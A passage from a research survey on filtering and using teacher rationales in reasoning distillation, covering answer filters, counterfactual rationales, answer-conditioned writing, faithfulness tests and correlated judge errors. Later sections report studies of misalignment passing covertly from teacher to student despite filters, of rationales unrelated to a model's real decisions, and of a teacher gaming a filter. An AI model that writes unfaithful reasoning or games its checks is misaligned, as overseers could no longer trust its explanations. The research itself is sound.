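The gains mostly disappeared when another team used a much stronger teacher. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) took three solutions per mathematics problem from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and trained students on 30,000 solutions chosen either at random or by MoRSD. Selection by MoRSD raised the average mathematics score from 11.4 to 12.5 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and from 31.5 to 32.4 for one with 3 billion, but lowered it from 51.8 to 50.7 for a Qwen model with 7 billion. Scores from repeated Qwen training runs on randomly chosen solutions had a standard deviation of 0.64 points, so changes of about one point in either direction mean little.

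### Why answer filters add little with a strong teacher

The largest set of experiments comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, who ran more than 1,000 of them to find the best training data for reasoning models. To test answer filters, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied each filter and drew 31,600 of the survivors. Every filtered set was therefore the same size, and a random selection of 31,600 answers served as the control. The student was Qwen2.5-7B. These are its results after training on mathematics:

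| Answers used for training | Average over eight benchmarks | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Answers without non-English text | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Answers verified by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Answers without long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 |

No filter beat random selection. Verification, the closest of these to a consistency filter, lowered the student's score by 1.6 points overall and 3.4 in mathematics, more than the normal variation between measurements. Guha and colleagues don't explain this result. One likely reason is that a verifier rejects more answers to hard questions, which leaves an easier training set. In another of their experiments, choosing harder questions or ones that call for long answers raised scores by about 4 to 6 points over random choice.

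For code and science, some filters did better than random selection, but training on all the answers did about as well. Guha and colleagues therefore used no answer filter in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers questions that combine text and images, also kept all 583,000 examples because filtering by length or difficulty lowered the student's scores, probably by making the answers less varied.

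Another study helps to explain why removing wrong answers can matter so little. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, deliberately damaged their training data to see what a student learns from long solutions. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on different versions of them. For one version, they used the same number of solutions with wrong final answers instead. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

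| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |

Training only on solutions with wrong answers still produced two-thirds of the improvement. Shuffling the steps removed almost all of it, even though each step was intact. Li and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns how to organise a long solution, including how to check its work and abandon a bad approach. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) summarises later work which also found that solutions with wrong answers can improve students, although solutions with right answers usually improve them more.

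These numbers give a rough idea of how much an answer check can achieve. In this experiment, training only on wrong answers lowered the student's score by 3.2 points. If the harm is proportional to the share of wrong answers, a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time lowers its student's score by about 0.6 points. That is close to the margin of error in Guha and colleagues' measurements, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

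This argument has limits. The student was a capable model that already knew the mathematics. Random digits also have no pattern it could learn, while a teacher's real mistakes often do, such as always misreading the same kind of sentence. One of the four benchmarks has only 30 questions, so the ten-point drop on it after training on wrong answers amounts to three questions.

A filter can also do harm by removing good examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues examined a filter that earlier researchers had used to compare two teachers fairly. It keeps a question only if both teachers answered it correctly, and it consistently made the students worse. On two tasks, closing nested brackets and sorting words, the stronger teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples as the weaker one. Once the filter made the two sets equal in size, most of the stronger teacher's advantage disappeared,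 which suggests that much of its benefit came from supplying more usable examples.

### When filtering pays

Filtering has produced large gains in other studies. West and colleagues' student improved by nine points after they filtered out more than 60% of its training data. When Lei and colleagues removed both filters from QR-Distill, their students scored 4 to 14 points lower.

The teacher's error rate explains part of the difference. About a fifth of GPT-3's statements were unacceptable in West and colleagues' study, and text-davinci-002 got most of its GSM8K answers wrong in Yan and colleagues' study. A better teacher makes fewer errors for a filter to remove, but the filter's false alarms stay roughly constant or become more common.

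The student's purpose also matters. In mathematics, the solution is a means to an answer, and a student can reach the right answer after learning from flawed examples. West and colleagues' student produced statements of everyday knowledge, and people judged the statements themselves, so any flaws it learned counted against it. DOCTOR is closer to this case, because its only output is a rationale, which another model uses as information about the conversation. If DOCTOR wrongly writes that Maya has cancelled her trip, no later step will correct the error. The null results from mathematics are therefore weak evidence against filtering DOCTOR's training data, although they are a good reason to ask for a proper control.

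In a small training set, each bad rationale has more influence, but so does each good one that the filter wrongly removes. Even correct deletions can leave too little data, as when Ho and colleagues' students got worse after filtering cut a set of 170 rationales to 123. Filtering a small set works best when there are few questions but many candidate rationales for each, because at least one can then remain for every question. DOCTOR had ten candidates per turn and kept about eight, so its filters removed very little variety.

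A filter is of little use if distillation doesn't help the student, so a developer should check that first. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest giving the teacher and the student a few worked examples of the task and comparing their accuracy, which takes little compute. When teachers led students by more than 30 percentage points, distillation usually helped. It did not reliably help on any of three tasks where the gap was between 20 and 30 points. It mostly made students worse on the mathematics benchmarks, where no gap exceeded 30 points.

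### Replacing or rewriting the rejects

A developer doesn't have to delete a rejected rationale. Luo and colleagues compared several alternatives for solutions that contain "failed steps", meaning attempts that the teacher started and then abandoned. A language model found such steps in 8,819 of 30,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the general score comes from science and other questions outside mathematics:

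| Treatment of solutions with failed steps | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| Keep them | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| Delete them | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| Replace them with DeepSeek-R1 solutions without failed steps | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| Replace them with solutions by a small model | 51.5 | 70.5 |
| Rewrite them | 54.2 | 71.1 |

Deleting the solutions lowered the mathematics score slightly, and replacing them with clean ones raised it slightly. This fits the idea that a filter's benefit depends on keeping the training set large, but each result is within a point of the unfiltered one, so the evidence is weak. Rewriting had a clearer effect. Luo and colleagues trained a small model, the Reformatter, to turn each solution into one that is predictable to the student and leads to the same answer. A rewrite earned no reward if it still contained a failed step or mentioned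 that it had been edited.

The 15-point gain in the general score mostly restores what the student lost in ordinary distillation. Replacing the 8,819 solutions with ones written by the Reformatter's starting model, which is the same size and family as the student, restored nearly as much. The student probably forgets less when part of its training text resembles its own writing. The benefit specific to rewriting is therefore the smaller gain in mathematics, which was 2.4 points over keeping the original solutions and 2.7 over using the starting model's replacements.

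These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that deleting steps did great damage. The results may differ because their deletions left gaps in the argument, whereas the Reformatter writes a new argument without gaps. Their student was also much larger, and may have been better able to learn from a solution that explores and backtracks.

In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues tried to repair a teacher's wrong solutions. DeepSeek V4 models served as teachers and answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. When an answer was wrong, the researchers gave the teacher the correct answer and asked it to update its reasoning. Correction made little difference. Three student models with 3 to 4 billion parameters averaged 52.5% after training on the corrected set and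 51.6% after training on the original one. With a shorter limit on the students' reasoning, the averages were 52.7% for the corrected set and 52.8% for the original. Having the teacher explain a known answer for every question made students worse, a risk that *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also mentions.

A much simpler change helped more. After each round of 1,024 reasoning examples, Goncharov and colleagues added 256 of the same questions with only the correct answer. With randomly chosen questions, this raised the average to 55.1%. Perhaps the students benefited from some training that didn't depend on the quality of the reasoning.

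### Teaching the student to follow a bad rationale

Bad rationales can also help train a student to base its answers on its rationales, which good ones can't do alone. A student trained to write a rationale and then an answer may learn to ignore the rationale, because it can often predict the answer from the question. Its rationales are then unfaithful, meaning they have nothing to do with its decisions. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training the student on rationales that lead to wrong answers.

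They first improve the good rationales. The teacher, GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters, sees the question and the correct answer a*, and writes the explanation one token at a time. Normally it would choose the most probable token. In SCOTT it chooses the token t with the highest value of

log P(t | a*) + log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)]

where a′ is a wrong answer or no answer, and each probability also depends on the question and the text so far. The second term favours tokens that become more probable when the teacher knows the correct answer. For the question whether the writer Sam Harris worships Shiva, the ordinary method produced the explanation that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva is a Hindu god, and thus that he does not. With the extra term, the teacher wrote that Harris is an atheist. In a sample of 100 questions, the share of rationales that people said supported the answer rose from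 48% to 63%.

The teacher then writes a counterfactual rationale r′ for each question q, as if a wrong answer a′ were correct. The student receives both q and r′, and has to produce the wrong answer:

L = − Σ log P_S(a′_i | q, r′, a′_<i)

Here a′_i is the i-th token of the wrong answer and a′_<i are the tokens before it. The sum covers only the answer, so the student learns to follow the bad rationale without learning to write one. For example, the correct answer to "Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries?" is no. If the rationale argues that the work is gentle and good for the back, the student is trained to answer yes. The question alone no longer determines the answer, so the student has to use the rationale. A label marks each example as factual or counterfactual so that the student doesn't learn to give wrong answers to ordinary questions.

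On four question sets, this training left accuracy about the same and made the student's rationales better predictors of its answers. Wang and colleagues also replaced half the tokens in the rationales at random. This lowered the CommonsenseQA accuracy of a student trained on human-written rationales by only 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on them. SCOTT's students lost more accuracy, and they gained more when the researchers supplied better rationales. The main measure of faithfulness is open to the leakage objection, though. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the measure is simply how much the rationales improve prediction of the student's answer, and many of the rationales end by stating that answer.

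SCOTT therefore makes a student easier to understand and correct, but not more accurate. Deleting bad rationales can't provide these benefits, because training only on good rationales never penalises the student for ignoring them.

### Teaching the student to correct a bad rationale

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also uses bad rationales to improve accuracy. In its method, CoPeD, the student has two tasks. In the first, it receives a question and writes a good rationale, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the second, it receives a question with a bad rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and writes a good rationale. The two tasks count equally in training, and the student never has to write a bad rationale.

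CoPeD also gives some of the good rationales more weight than others. If L_r is the student's loss on a rationale and L_a is its loss on the answer, the weight of an example is proportional to

exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ)

where τ controls how much the weights differ. Xie and colleagues describe the first two terms as a measure of overall reliability and the third as a measure of how well rationale and answer match. However, the sum of two numbers and the distance between them is always twice the larger number, so the formula simplifies to

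exp(−2 max(L_r, L_a) / τ)

An example therefore loses weight if the student's loss on either part is high, and the smaller loss has no effect. With τ = 5, the best value tested, an example whose larger loss is 1.5 gets two-thirds of the weight of one whose larger loss is 0.5. This is gentler than deleting examples, and it needs no critic. But a rationale can have a high loss because it is wrong or because it contains something the student hasn't learned yet, and the formula lowers its weight in either case.

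Xie and colleagues trained two students on rationales from ChatGPT for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The averages include four other test sets that the students had not trained for:

| Training | Llama 2 7B, BBH | Llama 2 7B, average | Mistral 7B, BBH | Mistral 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 58.5% | 44.3% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| SCOTT | 43.1% | 31.6% | 31.9% | 37.0% |
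| CoPeD, weights only | 60.9% | 49.4% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
| CoPeD, correction only | 63.1% | 51.8% | 74.4% | 59.8% |
| CoPeD, both | 69.8% | 52.9% | 75.2% | 61.2% |

Learning to correct bad rationales raised the averages by 6 to 8 points, and adding the weights raised them a little further. ChatGPT and GPT-4, acting as judges, rated 70% of Llama's rationales as supporting the correct answer, compared with 59% for standard distillation.

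SCOTT did far worse here than standard distillation, although it matched the alternatives in its designers' own tests. One possible reason is that it needs the teacher's probabilities to choose tokens, which Wang and colleagues could get from GPT-NeoX but a closed model like ChatGPT may not provide. The poor result may be due more to how SCOTT was adapted for ChatGPT than to the original method.

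In CoPeD, the teacher writes bad rationales on request, so the results are not quite evidence for keeping the ones a filter rejects. Xie and colleagues prompted the teacher for pairs of rationales that follow similar paths to different conclusions, so each bad rationale comes with a closely matched correction. The extra task also gives the student more training text than standard distillation does. The main comparison has no untrained student, so it can't rule out that some of these methods made the students worse than they were before training.

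Another weakness of prepared corrections is that practice with them may not carry over to the student's own work if the student would not make the mistakes being corrected. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) discusses this problem, and its method keeps a correction only if the student could plausibly have reached the point where the reasoning goes wrong.

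Of these methods, CoPeD's correction task would be the easiest to add to DOCTOR, because most turns have several accepted rationales, any of which could serve as the correction for a rejected one. SCOTT's training doesn't fit, because DOCTOR writes only the rationale and another model writes the reply. When the consistency filter rejects a sound rationale by mistake, deleting it does little harm if eight others remain, but the correction task would train the student to treat it as wrong. The rejects may be more valuable for improving the critic than for training the student. If people read a few thousand of them and confirmed which were really inconsistent, the critic could be trained on natural errors from a teacher that was given the whole conversation. DOCTOR's critic had none of those in its training data.

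## Which faults pass both filters?

A rationale can meet the criteria of both DOCTOR filters and still be poor training data. The teacher may have worked backward from the answer, or given a reason that did not influence its output. The text may also carry traits of the teacher that no reader could detect. And because filters make mistakes, a rationale that passes can contain an error that the filter and the teacher share.

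### Written backward from the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured what happens when a teacher sees the answer before it writes. Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem. The other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only rationales that ended in the correct answer, and only the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B in the same way, one on each set. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three training runs:

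| Test | Answer hidden from teacher | Answer shown to teacher | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, easiest level only | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, hardest level only | 89.8% | 70.9% | 18.9 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-style) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
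| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

(The AIME figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding.)

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on its own unaided reasoning left that score almost unchanged, but training on reasoning it had written with the answer in view lowered it by 16 points. The correctness check couldn't prevent the drop, because every rationale in both sets ended in the right answer. The AIME test has only 60 problems, so the 27-point gap there is about 16 problems, but it was nearly the same in all three runs.

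The rationales written with the answer in view were usually shorter, but length wasn't the cause. When Lee and colleagues shortened the others to match, the student still scored 95.0%. The clearest difference was that the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the rationales written with the answer in view, compared with 27% of the others.

To see whether this mattered, the researchers divided the rationales written with the answer in view into those that stated it early and those that didn't, and trained a student on each group. The student trained on early-answer rationales scored 64.2%, and the other scored 86.2%. Differences between the problems explain very little of this gap, even though easy problems let a writer reach the answer sooner, because students trained on the unaided rationales for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%. The researchers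 then deleted only the line that first stated the answer from each early-answer rationale, typically 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited rationales scored 88.8%.

Lee and colleagues think these rationales justify a known answer instead of searching for an unknown one, and that a student can't use this habit without being told the answer. The students' behaviour fits that explanation. The student trained on such rationales wrote longer solutions than the other student and failed to answer within the limit on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4%.

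Most of the harm came from asking the teacher to argue toward the answer. When the prompt still included the answer but instructed the teacher to derive it and state it only at the end, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7. Just showing the answer therefore seems to cause a loss of about a point.

The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models. Lee and colleagues could predict it fairly well before training by measuring how much more often a model stated the answer early when it could see the answer. For NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-8B, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points and found 17.6. For Qwen3-1.7B, they predicted 24.4 and found 29.8. A developer could run this check on a small sample of rationales, though a pattern based on eight models may not hold for all others.

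Many developers show the teacher the answer only when it has failed to solve a problem alone. This was less harmful, but the resulting rationales still lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2% when they made up 46% of the training data. The score fell even though these rationales added problems that the student would otherwise not have trained on.

The students in the multiple-choice tests had trained on mathematics, so their results show that the damage didn't spread to multiple-choice questions, not that a teacher can safely explain known answers to such questions. In experiments by Goncharov and colleagues, students got worse on a multiple-choice test when the teacher had explained a known answer for every training question.

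### Why readers miss it

People may even prefer rationales that a model wrote after being given the correct answer. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo write about 250,000 rationales for Chinese-language tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They first tried several prompts and had two annotators score the rationales. Those written with the correct label in the prompt scored clearly higher, so the researchers always included the label.

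The researchers worried that some rationales would reveal that the label had been provided. After removing rationales with the wrong final answer, they searched the rest for phrases such as "supports the given label", and annotators deleted those sentences or rewrote the logic. About 50 rationales in 10,000 needed editing. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 1,300, a manageable number to edit.

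But a search for phrases finds only the rationales that mention the label. In one of the paper's examples, two questions both ask what "lily" means, and the researchers deliberately told the model that the questions did not match. The rationale first acknowledges that both questions ask for the same thing, then argues that some contexts might call for a more precise expression and concludes that the questions don't fully match. The search would miss this rationale because it never mentions the label, although the model plainly started from it. The same kind of reasoning is much harder to notice when the label is correct, because the conclusion is true.

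Shi and colleagues did not train a student on rationales written without labels, so their study can't show whether the editing helped.

### Would the same happen with conversations?

DOCTOR's teacher, ChatGPT, was also shown the answer, which was the real reply. Nobody has tested how this affected the student, but there are good reasons to expect some harm. The instruction ChatGPT received to keep the last step closely related to the reply resembles the one that caused most of the harm in mathematics. The harm can also occur when the student and teacher are different models. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rationales from two unrelated families of models, showing those teachers the answer lowered the student's score by 10 and 15 points.

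Other features of the task suggest the harm would be smaller. Conversation rarely needs a long derivation, and the easiest mathematics problems showed no loss. DOCTOR's three-step format puts the guess about the reply last, which resembles the instruction to derive the answer first. Qwen3-8B also had strong reasoning ability to lose, whereas OPT-1.3B was not a reasoning model. Any harm would probably be invented reasons, such as Viggo's love of coffee.

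A developer could look for backward writing by calculating the reply's probability after each of the rationale's three steps. A large jump after the first step would suggest that the teacher started from the reply. This takes three calculations per rationale, while DOCTOR's filter needs one. The probability can also jump early because the explanation is obvious, so someone would have to read the flagged cases.

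Hiding the reply from ChatGPT would prevent the problem. ChatGPT would then write more rationales that fit some other sensible reply, and the helpfulness filter would reject many of them. Even if only half as many passed, the developer could make up the loss by doubling the number of candidates, which would add about $1,200 at the price Chae and colleagues paid. The developer would also lose turns with surprising replies, because no rationale written without seeing the reply would pass.

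### True reasons that made no difference

Suppose Tom offers to drive Maya because he wants to see her before she leaves, and would have offered even if the trains ran all night. The rationale about the trains is still true and still makes his offer easier to predict, but it isn't why he made the offer. Such a rationale is unfaithful, and neither filter can detect this because neither checks what caused the output.

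A student can learn to produce good replies from reasons like this one. The danger is greater when people read a model's rationales to understand or check its decisions, because the rationales may be sensible yet have nothing to do with those decisions.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, used four tests of whether a model's answer depends on its rationale. They replaced the rationale with dots, cut it short at different points, swapped it for one that argued for another answer, and kept it while changing the question. If the rationale determines the answer, the first three changes should alter the answer and the last should not. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The score for cutting the rationale short measures how much of it the model needed, and the other three scores are the proportion of answers that changed.

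| Test | Original model | Training only | Masking only | Both (CASE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace rationale with dots (higher is better) | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.610 | 0.636 |
| Cut rationale short (higher is better) | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.281 |
| Swap rationale (higher is better) | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.976 |
| Change question (lower is better) | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 92.2% | 94.6% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

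The original model gave the same answer 96% of the time when dots replaced its reasoning, so it rarely needed the rationale. But when the researchers swapped in reasoning for a different answer, the model changed its answer 96% of the time. A developer who ran only the swap test would conclude that the rationales were highly faithful.

CASE tries to fix this in two stages. The first trains the model on ordinary examples and three altered versions of each: one with a rationale for a wrong answer, one with a misleading hint in the question, and one with the question removed. On the altered versions, the model learns to produce the answer that the rationale supports, but not to write the rationale. This is close to the method in SCOTT. The second stage uses masking to stop the model from attending to the question while it writes the answer.

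Masking produced most of the improvement. Part of that improvement is a direct result of the masking, because a model that can't access the question has little information left once dots replace the rationale. Some information about the question can still reach the answer through the model's internal representation of the rationale, which was formed while the model had access to the question.

CASE did not improve every score. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, changing the question altered 48% of Llama's answers after CASE, up from 38% before. Wang and colleagues masked only 80% of each question because masking all of it would hide the claim that the model has to judge.

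The method needs three extra training examples for each original one. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with a closed teacher such as ChatGPT. Answers took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 for the original model. The dots test is simpler for a developer who only wants to screen rationales, because it takes one more answer per rationale. But discarding every rationale that failed it would have removed 96% of Llama's output on ARC-Easy and 29% on StrategyQA. Very few rationales are necessary for the answer on easy questions, so keeping only those would leave almost nothing to train on.

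Programs can check reasoning more exactly in artificial problems. Puduppully and Iyer (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used school-level mathematics problems in which a program can identify every quantity and dependency that a solution should use. They found correct answers with invalid reasoning, which can't be a true account of how the model got those answers. When asked a different question about the same problem, the models also wrote out calculations that belonged to the original question. Models trained on swapped reasoning still scored well on familiar kinds of problem, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a student's rationales mean anything.

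DOCTOR adds a further gap between rationale and reply, because one model writes the rationale and another, ChatGPT, writes the reply. A developer could measure how much the reply depends on the rationale by giving ChatGPT a rationale from a different conversation and seeing whether the reply changes. The replacement would have to be plausible, because ChatGPT was allowed to ignore misleading rationales.

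### Traits that no reader can find

A teacher often has several equally good ways to continue a text, and its choices among them can carry information about the teacher. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can pick up this information, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists also came to prefer owls.

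The effect also occurred with reasoning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports Cloud and colleagues' finding that students became misaligned, meaning they behaved in harmful or dishonest ways, after training on chains of thought from a misaligned teacher. Filtering the text for signs of misalignment did not prevent this.

Askin and colleagues ran similar experiments with openly available models. They trained teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and had them respond to harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any responses that still seemed harmful, and students trained on the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful but coherent responses was 6.7% before training, 57.6% for the students and 83.3% for their teachers. When the teachers solved mathematics problems instead, the students'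 rate was 25.6%, even though these students trained on six times as many examples.

Some of the transfer through everyday responses may come from slightly bad advice that Gemini missed. Mathematics solutions, which are common training data for students, are much less likely to contain such advice. In another version of the experiment, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher only scored the words. Removing the 15% to 20% of responses that Gemini rejected did not change how misaligned the student became.

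The usual explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same model. Suppose training has moved the teacher's parameters a short way in a direction that produces a preference for owls and also slightly changes which numbers it generates. If the student started with the same parameters, training it on those numbers tends to move its parameters in a similar direction, which produces the owl preference too. A student with different starting parameters might learn to match the numbers by moving in a different direction. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points.

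Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small models. They gave teachers a favourite animal and trained students on the teachers' numbers, varying what the two models had in common. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those runs:

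| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer was much weaker without it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal could be very simple. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, the Pythia models still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect.

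Researchers have disagreed about how fragile subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) linked it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small adjustment to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. They found transfer only at middling ranks and none when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt and 1% of the time under one that called it Qwen.

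Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the finding about rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank separately, transfer became steadily stronger as the rank fell. With about 26,000 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the lowest rank named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained in full. Other ways of restraining the student's training had the same effect. Full training could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* also reports stronger transfer with more data.

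For DOCTOR, the risk from this kind of hidden signal is probably small, because ChatGPT and OPT-1.3B come from different companies and have different starting parameters. The risk is much greater when a model trains on its own output or that of a modified copy. Some traits can also pass between model families through ordinary written answers. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and model judges could often spot traces of those traits by reading the text, so a better filter might catch them.

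Choosing a teacher from another family is the simplest precaution, but Luo and colleagues' student kept more of its general ability when some of its training text came from a model of its own family. Training the whole student instead of using LoRA may help with small datasets, but it takes more memory. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that another proposed remedy, liminal training, did not stop the transfer in a small image-recognition test.

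Reading the rationales won't reveal these faults, so a developer has to test the student. One way is to train a second student on rationales from a clean copy of the teacher and compare the two, which doubles the amount of training. The developer also has to test for the right trait. Feng and colleagues recommend using both direct questions and everyday tasks, because some students replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's favourite in their stories.

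### Errors that the filter shares with the teacher

A filter is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the teacher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own company or family.

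Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. More accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters disagreed and may have followed unwritten conventions.

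A shared blind spot greatly reduces the value of a second critic. Suppose that each of two critics misses 20% of bad rationales. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same rationale only 4% of the time:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Now suppose that 15% of the bad rationales contain a kind of error that neither critic can detect. To reach the same overall rate of 20%, each must miss about 5.9% of the others. The share that both miss is then

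0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 0.153

The second critic lowers the share of bad rationales that get through from 20% to about 15%, rather than to the 4% expected if the two critics' errors were independent. Adding more critics with the same blind spot could not bring it below 15%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors. This makes a misleading majority less convincing, but it can't reveal an error that every judge misses.

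DOCTOR's parts are closely related, because ChatGPT also wrote the critic's training examples and GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations Cosmo was trained on. If these models tend to take sarcastic remarks literally, for example, a rationale that makes the same mistake may pass both filters. People chose the critic's good examples, which gave the system some outside influence, but nobody has measured how much this helped.

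The problem can grow if a developer keeps adjusting the teacher to pass the same filter. Suppose 90 of 100 rationales are sound, eight contain errors the filter catches, and two contain errors it misses. Filtering once leaves 92 rationales, two of them bad. If the developer then rewards the teacher for passing the filter, rationales with undetected errors get the same reward as sound ones. The pass rate can rise to 100% while undetected errors become more common, particularly if flawed rationales are easier to write than sound ones. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt and keeping whichever version passes most often can have the same effect, but more slowly.

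Chae and colleagues didn't train ChatGPT against their filters, so DOCTOR largely avoids this danger. Little direct evidence shows how quickly it would appear in rationale distillation, but it is plausible because Juneja and colleagues' method depends on a model learning to write flawed steps that a critic accepts. They kept training the critic on those steps, which is one way to prevent the problem, but this requires repeated training and a reliable way to tell which new steps are wrong.

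A safeguard that takes less work is to have people label a fresh sample of accepted rationales after every major change to the teacher or its prompt, and never use those labels to choose what passes. At a minute each, 800 labels take about 13 hours. If the pass rate rises while the labelled error rate stays the same or gets worse, the teacher is getting better at satisfying the filter but not at explaining. For arithmetic and code, a program that recalculates the numbers or runs the tests can do some of this checking, and it is unlikely to miss the same errors as a language model.
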